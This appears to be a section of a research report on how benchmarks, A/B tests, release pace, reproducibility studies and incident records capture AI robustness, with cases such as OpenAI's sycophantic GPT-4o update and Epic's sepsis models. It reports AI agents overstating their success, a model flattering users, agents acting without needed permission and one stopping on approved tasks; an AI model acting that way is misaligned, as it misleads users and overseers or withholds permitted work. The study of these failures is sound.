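Little direct evidence exists on how much benchmark scores sway buyers. GAO describes no agency purchase based on a public score, and neither company survey measured how scores affected the choice of a model. The closest evidence is in Pan and colleagues' interviews. Engineers tried the most powerful models available to them and chose by how well each worked in their own application. Teams could afford the strongest models because running them cost very little compared with the experts' time they saved.

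Even if every buyer ran careful tests before signing, scores could still affect which models buyers adopt by influencing which ones they test. If a team tests only the top three models on a leaderboard, it never tries a more robust model in fifth place.

Buyers also can't learn much about a finished product from its model's score. Lu and colleagues tested commercial agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, such as screening résumés and choosing components within a budget. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53 in OpenAI's Codex. The model was the same, so the 11-point gap came entirely from the scaffold around it. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that, in their experience, the quality of a vendor's support affected results more than the quality of its algorithms.

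Researchers could measure the effect of scores more directly by asking purchasing officials to choose between the same systems with and without results from repeated runs, or by checking whether a model's sales rise when it takes first place on a leaderboard by a margin too small to matter. Without such studies, the claim that buyers reward average scores rests mostly on theory and on how prominently developers advertise those scores.

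### When the buyer sets the test

Some large buyers are trying to write the tests themselves. In March 2026, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common "evaluation harness", software that runs different AI systems through the same tests and records the results. The program, MYSTIC DEPOT, would evaluate any vendor's system against criteria the government defines, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026).

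The request covers much that leaderboards leave out. The harness should simulate failing networks and stressful conditions, attack systems with hostile instructions, and automatically evaluate new models as they appear. Its benchmarks should be hard to game and work with both secret and unclassified material. According to Jamison (2026) in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, vendors must explain how they would set scoring rules and use open models to establish fair baselines.

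Another part of the request would test people and AI together to find out whether such teams do better "than either humans or AI alone" (quoted in Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). This matters for any buyer that relies on supervision, because a test of the AI alone will not show whether the reviewer in the earlier example catches 50% of mistakes or 90%.

Companies had less than two weeks, until March 24, to respond, and no award appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The need is clear. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, reports that only about 2% of benchmarking studies concern defense. Most of those deal with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, which leaves out much of what armed forces might use AI for.

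Civilian agencies are making similar efforts. In July 2026, NIST announced a program that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Using exclusive data should reduce contamination. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the program's first subjects. In September, GAO published a draft of its *Testing and Evaluation Guide* for agencies that buy ready-made commercial products.

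A shared harness would spare each agency the cost of building its own tests and give developers a reason to prepare for the conditions it simulates. But developers would be rewarded for robustness only if the results affected who wins contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* therefore proposes that the Department of Defense require vendors to take part in benchmarking before an award, train procurement officers to use the results, and repeat the tests after deployment. The memo acknowledges that experts have not agreed on how often to repeat them.

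## What do product metrics and release schedules reward?

Once a system has users, its developer can also compare versions by how often people come back, how many tasks they complete, how long they wait and how much each answer costs to produce. These metrics are totals or averages over many users, so they can hide rare failures much as a benchmark score does.

### How a team picks the version to release

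OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested ChatGPT updates at the time. Staff first ran offline benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics and programming. Experienced employees then talked to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations and deception, but mainly to track progress, so a bad result would not necessarily stop a release.

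If a version did well, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two groups. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

A/B tests have an advantage over leaderboards. They use requests from the product's own users, so the mix of cases is close to the one the system will face. Because assignment to the old or new version is random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the new version.

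### Why an A/B test can miss rare harm

Suppose a team tests the old and new versions of a product on one million sessions each. The new version raises return visits from 50% to 50.25% but doubles serious failures from 10 to 20. Statisticians judge whether luck could explain a difference by dividing it by its standard error. They usually treat the difference as clear if the result, called z, is above about 2.

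| | Old version | New version | Difference | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 500,000 | 502,500 | 2,500 | 707 | 3.5 |
| Serious failures | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

The test clearly detects a tiny gain in return visits but not a doubling of serious failures, so a team that requires a clear result before acting would release the new version.

That would be a misreading of the data, which are compatible with anything from a 6% fall in the failure rate to a fourfold rise. The best estimate is still that failures doubled. On that estimate, the new version brings 250 extra return visits for each extra failure, so the team should reject it if one serious failure outweighs 250 return visits.

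A larger test, with about 2.4 million sessions per version, would have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, and a popular product can collect that many quickly. Counting the failures is harder because somebody has to notice that an answer was dangerous or that a refund went to the wrong person, while software records every return visit automatically. If the team recognizes only one failure in ten, it needs about 24 million sessions per version for the same chance.

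The missed failures add up after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each of them had just one session a week, the doubling in this example would cause 5,000 additional serious failures a week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Sycophancy is a failure of robustness because the substance of an answer changes with what the user seems to want to hear.

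OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a new version had to pass. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

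Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users of the winner, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and praise the user. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

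Unlike the failure in the table, the flattery was common. The A/B test did not detect it because it measured approval, and people approved of being flattered. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice. The training had used the same kind of feedback, so the test was poorly suited to catching the distortions it had caused.

A rise in return visits also does not show by itself that users are better off. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, which is often true. But in OpenAI's research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

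OpenAI promised several changes after the episode:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the A/B results were good.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- Announcements would list an update's known limitations.

If reliability problems can block a release, staff should have more reason to work on them, as they do with blocking criteria on FrontierCode. However, OpenAI still decides when a problem is bad enough to block a release. The sycophancy tests were technically feasible before the episode, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own.

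The version OpenAI restored in April was also somewhat sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and programming. In August it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and which outside experts considered safer, though some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The memo shows that commercial pressure continued, but it does not show that OpenAI lowered its standards to meet the goal.

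### Does it pay for an agent to stop and ask?

An agent can do harm by continuing when it should have asked the user a question. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that common product metrics encourage this. They call the incentive to proceed without the information or permission a task requires "compliance bias." An agent that asks more questions tends to have a lower completion rate and need more conversation turns per task, even when every question was justified. These effects are visible at once, while the harm from a wrong action may appear much later and be hard to trace to the agent.

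One of their test requests is to give Sarah a $500 bonus at a company with two employees named Sarah. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 payments, of which 100 are ambiguous in this way. An agent that guesses completes all 1,000 but pays the wrong person about 50 times. An agent that asks needs an extra turn in 100 cases, and if 20 of those users never reply, it completes only 980. The agent that guesses has the higher completion rate, 100% to 98%, but the agent that asks makes more correct payments, 98% to 95%. The argument is therefore strongest where a company counts a task as complete once the agent has finished and nobody verifies the result.

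Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian present no company data on how often this happens. To test a remedy, they gave seven models 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of them the agent should have stopped, and in the other 24 the user had already given the necessary approval. They ran each model with instructions to be quick, then with instructions to be careful, and finally with added software that checked each action before it happened. The table gives their results for four of the models.

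| Model | Measure | Told to be quick | Told to be careful | With software checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stopped when it should | 53% | 83% | 90% |
| | Completed approved tasks | 79% | 4% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stopped when it should | 51% | 63% | 88% |
| | Completed approved tasks | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stopped when it should | 62% | 76% | 90% |
| | Completed approved tasks | 29% | 8% | 79% |
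| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stopped when it should | 80% | 82% | 91% |
| | Completed approved tasks | 46% | 63% | 92% |

With the software checks, GPT-4o stopped more often when it should and also completed more of the approved tasks. So a developer does not always have to make a system less useful to make it more cautious. But that version also had an extra instruction not to ask again once the user had agreed, which may account for part of the gain in completed tasks.

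The results give only mixed support to the idea that incentives have produced agents that rush ahead. The first set of instructions included "Do not delay", which would make almost any agent less cautious. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete 17 of the 24 approved tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian count this as a second form of compliance bias, but an incentive to proceed does not explain why an agent stops too often. The sample of approved tasks is also very small. Each handwritten scenario has five rewordings, so the 24 tasks probably come from only four originals.

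Developers do get some reward for making models more restrained. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) advertises the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse.

### How quickly do developers test and release models?

The economics of software markets suggests that early releases can win customers, and companies are releasing models quickly in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, released in November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored one point higher than its predecessor, Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, cost about 17% less per task and took about 40% less time. An agent that checked its work twice would look worse on measures like these unless the checking also raised its score, because it would be slower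 and more expensive.

A company can release models often and still test each one for a long time if it has enough staff and computers. For example, if it releases a model every two weeks and tests each one for eight weeks, it has four models in testing at any time. If it can test only one model at a time, the same release schedule leaves two weeks for each.

There is more direct evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). A former employee also criticized OpenAI for testing intermediate versions of its models. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical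 to the final models, that automation had made testing more efficient, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Other complaints concern late or missing documents. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Three weeks later, it published a six-page model card, a document that describes how developers built and tested a model. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise made at an international summit. Google said it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers. It had already told Fortune (2025) that it tested the model before release. If so, the delay kept buyers from seeing the results but did not make the model less robust.

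OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research agent weeks late. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. Benchmark scores therefore affected how much safety information the public received.

A more recent dispute is about which risks a company assesses. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group says OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without the risk ratings it had promised in its own published framework, including one for loss of human control. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law, and it published evaluations of both models under a different framework.

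Outside testers still work to short deadlines. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release. METR (2026) had the same amount of time with Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Some models reach outside testers earlier. METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 that date from September 23. But METR had examined an early snapshot, so its findings may not apply exactly to the finished model. All three evaluations focused mainly on how far the models could speed up AI research, and did not measure robustness in ordinary use.

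### Does a faster pace make systems less robust?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how the length of testing affects how often models later fail. Companies publish little about either, and models also change in other ways between releases. In Princeton's tests, newer agents generally broke fewer rules even though releases had remained frequent, but they might have improved more with longer testing.

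Computing time is probably not the main limit. Running 30,000 trials, the number needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, would take 10,500 hours at Neon's average of 21 minutes per task. Forty-four copies running around the clock could finish in ten days for about $193,000, which supports OpenAI's point about automation. But if a person spent five minutes checking each result, checking them all would take 31 people ten working days.

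Good test tasks may be even scarcer. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. Extra weeks would help an evaluator in that position only if it used them to write new tests.

The GPT-4o update failed partly because OpenAI had neither a test for sycophancy nor a rule that let its expert testers' doubts stop the release. Haste alone doesn't explain the failure. The testers had already warned the company, and running the same offline and A/B tests for longer would probably have produced the same favorable results.

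### When early release makes a system more robust

Some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI argues that its tests cannot predict every problem and that public use helps it find the rest. Laboratory tests and buyers' short pilots can easily miss rare failures.

Developers can limit the damage with a staged rollout, which gives a new version to a small share of users first. In the earlier example, a product has 500 million sessions a week, and an update doubles serious failures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. If the team gives the update to 1% of sessions and compares them with an equal number on the old version, it can expect about 100 failures against 50 in the first week, a clear difference (z ≈ 4.1). The team can then withdraw the update after about 50 additional failures, instead of the 5,000 that a full release would have caused in a week.

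A staged release works well only if the first users resemble the later ones. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request so that they could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public in July 2026. Such partners may find dangerous capabilities that ordinary users would miss, but they are unlikely to use a chatbot the way a lonely teenager would.

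The damage must also be reversible. A developer can restore an earlier model within a day, but this does not bring back a deleted database or recover a payment. Agents that delete databases or make payments still need the isolated copies and human checks that some teams already use.

Finally, a company can fix a failure only if somebody notices it. Users complained about HH immediately, and OpenAI changed its instructions within three days and then withdrew it. OpenAI took much longer to address harm to vulnerable users. In March 2025, its leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The people most affected often valued those conversations and kept coming back, and their return visits would have registered as success in the product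 metrics.

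## Do reported results hold up when others test them?

A developer's own metrics can make a harmful product look successful, so it matters whether outsiders get the same results. They can rerun the original code to see if it gives the same number, or correct or repeat the study to see if it leads to the same conclusion. They can also test the system on people or in places not involved in its development, which researchers call external validation.

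Only external validation measures robustness directly. A program that scores 90% because of a bug will score 90% again on another computer, and a carefully repeated study may draw its patients from the same hospital. Reruns and repeated studies can still help a buyer by exposing a score that was wrong from the start.

### How test answers leak into training

Data leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the training process, or when the model gets other clues that it would not have in real use. This inflates the model's score. Suppose 20% of the test cases are copies of training cases that the model has memorized. If it gets 75% of new cases right, it will score 80% (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 100).

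Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that documented errors in 17 fields. Leakage turned up in every field and affected 294 studies. They distinguish eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The training and test data are not properly separate. Some researchers hold back no test data at all, while others use the test data when they choose which variables to include.
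- The model uses information it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about. One study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

The total of 294 is a minimum, and it doesn't show how common leakage is. Most of the reviews checked only the text of each study, and many errors are visible only in the code. A later list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. The proportion of studies with leakage varies greatly between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging. A study with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion, but its evidence is weaker than it looked.

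### The civil-war models

To find out how much such errors matter, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed research on predicting civil wars from facts such as a country's income and poverty rate. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

They compared models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case, here an outbreak of war, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

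Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used separate test data and published all their code and data. Four contained leakage, and only those four claimed an advantage for complex models. In one, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others misused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth included variables that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

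All four papers appeared in leading political science journals. Rerunning their code would not have exposed the errors, because the same analysis would have produced the same faulty numbers. But nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone, so it helped that the researchers had published their code.

Small test sets were another weakness. One of the 12 papers reported an AUROC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

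### How often published numbers can be reproduced

More recently, *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rerun gives the published number. The researchers started with 742 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had singled out in 2026. Of these, 241 had published code and were not purely theoretical. The researchers sampled 50 of the 241 at random, then dropped 14 because of missing material, high computing needs or reliance on closed models. The remaining 36 papers contained 1,463 measurements of the kind they wanted to check.

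Five people tried to reproduce each measurement on separate servers, with help from coding agents. A published number counted as compatible if it lay within

mean ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

where s is the standard deviation of the five results. The margin was never less than 1% of the mean. If the five runs averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 1, any published score from about 77 to 83 would pass.

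| Result of the rerun | Measurements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible, with similar results each time | 701 | 47.9% |
| Compatible, but results varied more | 328 | 22.4% |
| Ran, but the number did not match | 183 | 12.5% |
| Could not run because of missing files, software problems or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

In total, 70.3% of the measurements were compatible. More than half of the rest never produced a number to compare, so they can't be counted as wrong. Among the 1,212 measurements that people could repeat, about 85% matched. But the margin for a match is wide where results vary a lot, so a match in the second row is weaker evidence than one in the first. The sample also leaves out papers without code, which are probably harder to reproduce.

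A rerun that gives a different number does not always mean the original result was wrong. The code published with one paper labeled all 10,000 test images as the same kind of object. An agent using that code measured an error score of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. After the labels were fixed, the agent got 2.288. The researchers had apparently used working code but published a broken version.

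Wang and colleagues also had an AI agent prepare repaired code, installation steps and a guide for each paper. On measurements that people had already confirmed, four AI agents succeeded 76.4% of the time on average with the original code and 92.6% with the repaired package. Each package cost about $140 in model fees. Most of the benefit goes to whoever reruns the experiment later, so the original researchers have little financial reason to prepare one.

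In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of reproducing one central result from each of 100 papers presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the original researchers had released their code, data and trained model. Without the trained model the best rate was 27%, and without the code it was 15%.

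These low rates reflect the agents' limitations more than problems with the papers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up early. Because of the cost, Salunkhe and colleagues did not test any models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. No people attempted the same reproductions, so when an agent followed the method correctly but got a different number, nobody could tell whether the agent or the paper was wrong. Agents also overstated their success, claiming 128 successes in 400 attempts when a separate audit confirmed only 73.

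### How much results vary between training runs

Some disagreement comes from the random seed, as with the 50 copies of ResNet-50. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) repeated 186 experiments 100 times each, using models that classify images or forecast quantities over time.

Average performance did not reliably indicate how much results varied. The two were uncorrelated for image models and only moderately correlated for forecasting models. The forecasting models also produced nearly three times as many unusually bad results as the image models.

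Most studies train a model only three to ten times, which is too few to reveal rare bad results. If 2% of training runs turn out badly, a researcher who does five has a 90% chance of seeing no bad runs. With 100 runs, the chance falls to 13%. This matters more to an organization that retrains a model on its own data, because the new model may be a bad one, than to a buyer whose developer has trained one model and tested it well.

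### Epic's first sepsis model

Rerunning an experiment does not show whether a system works somewhere new. Image models lost accuracy on a rebuilt ImageNet test, and a more serious example comes from hospitals. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff if the score is high enough.

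Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own hospital and found 0.63. These were the results with alerts set at a score of 6:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

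The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, which is its specificity. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were right, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. A lower alert threshold would have caught more cases but caused more false alarms.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies. One member of the team said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the company's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Jercich's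 *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

A later study showed how much leakage could affect the score. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its clues, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated the AUROC for 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations in three ways:

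| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 |

The same model at the same hospital could therefore look very good or no better than chance. The last figure is the most relevant for a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors notice a problem. It is also a harder test, since the model had less information that early. But even an accurate warning is of little use if it arrives after treatment has begun.

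### Do vendors always overstate performance?

Epic also sells other prediction tools. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the results of external tests of Epic's tools and compared them with Epic's figures.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | External AUROC (combined) |
|---|---|---|
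| A patient's condition getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Every external result was lower than Epic's, but the result for the tool for patients getting worse was very close. Some of the other comparisons are less fair than they seem. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients, and the largest study, of adults aged 65 or older, found 0.82.

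An average also hides differences between hospitals. In one study of nine hospitals, the AUROC of the first sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with sepsis models from many developers. The average AUROC across 34 studies was 0.913, but the paper estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could score from 0.660 to 0.983. Many of the studies reused the same few public datasets. A hospital that knows only the average therefore has little idea how well a model will perform there.

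### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four American health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

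| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time external testing broadly confirmed the vendor's claims. The new model also did better at every site than the old one, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, with 7% to 14% of its alerts correct. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model still scored 0.80 to 0.90, so its accuracy evidently depended much less on what doctors already knew.

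Most alerts were still false, largely because sepsis is uncommon. Among 10,000 Michigan patients in the test, about 410 had sepsis, and the model caught 246 of them. It also raised a false alarm for 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630 people. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

A hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold. A score of 14 was enough to catch 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory's threshold was 37, which would have missed more of Michigan's cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better for patients who arrive with sepsis than for those who develop it in the hospital, and Michigan and Oregon had more cases that developed in the hospital.

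The last column of the table matters for worst-case reliability. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

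The study may also overstate the model's accuracy because clinicians could see the alerts. An alert may have prompted them to order the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis. But sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though nobody had yet published an external test of it across several health systems. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version four years after the Michigan study. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

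### A system that did well in a randomized trial

AI has done better in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the program Transpara rated each woman's risk, sent most mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

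| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists who used AI found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. An earlier analysis found that AI cut their reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

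The trial's main purpose was to count interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings or within two years of the last one. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. So the trial met its goal but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Even with so many women, the comparison was based on only about 82 cases with AI and 93 without.

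This trial is stronger evidence than an AUROC calculated from old records. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, and the two-year follow-up revealed cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. The trial also measured how radiologists and AI performed together, which is what patients experience. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies funded it, so the vendor did not have to pay the whole cost of proving its product worked.

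Reported results may not carry over to another program or country. Google's mammography system caught 54.1% of cancers in a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran the system alongside normal care at 12 sites, they found a distribution shift and had to adjust its thresholds. Staff could correct the problem because they tested the system before it affected patients.

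### Why a failed test does not reveal a motive

External tests can show that a system performs worse than its developer reported, but the shortfall can have several causes. Epic's first sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 in external testing, which doesn't show which causes apply. Epic may have had little commercial reason to look for weaknesses, it may have chosen a poor definition of sepsis in good faith, or its three test sites may have differed from other hospitals.

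The four civil-war papers with errors were exactly the four that favored complex models. If errors had nothing to do with a paper's conclusion, the chance of this would be 1 in 495. Leakage can produce this pattern even when the mistake is accidental, because complex models benefit from it more easily. Researchers who made the mistake would have seen a large advantage for complex models and reported it. Kapoor and Narayanan point to hype and a bias toward publishing striking results, but also to a lack of expertise and of common standards.

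Epic's second model shows that a better sepsis predictor was technically possible within a few years, but not whether Epic built it because of the outside criticism, customer pressure or plans it already had. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what Epic knew about the first model's weaknesses, when it knew, and what fixing them would have cost.

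## What do incident databases and recalls show?

External tests can show that a system performs worse than its developer reported, but not how often this harms anyone. Records of failures in actual use come closer to showing that. The two main sources are databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and software compile mostly from news stories, and recalls of medical devices.

### How a failure gets into a database

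The AI Incident Database lists events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes a distinct incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on a story they happened to read.

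The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. A news service supplies articles grouped by event, and a language model sorts the events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor may count one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart. The monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026. The AI Incident Database had reached only incident number 1828 by mid-November, and much of the difference comes from how the two collect cases.

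Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in an incident database. Somebody has to detect it, recognize that AI was involved, keep a record and tell others. Then the database has to pick up the report and judge that it fits its definition. A case with a 90% chance of passing each stage has a 53% chance of appearing, but at 50% per stage the chance falls to 1.6%. A fatal robotaxi crash in an American city is close to the 90% case. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes people in certain postcodes, or a refund that goes to the wrong customer, is closer to the 50% case.

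Good supervision also keeps failures out of the record. In one AI Incident Database entry, a sepsis alert, reportedly from an AI system, could have led to inappropriate fluid treatment for a dialysis patient if a clinician had not intervened. Reviewers presumably correct many other mistakes that never become public.

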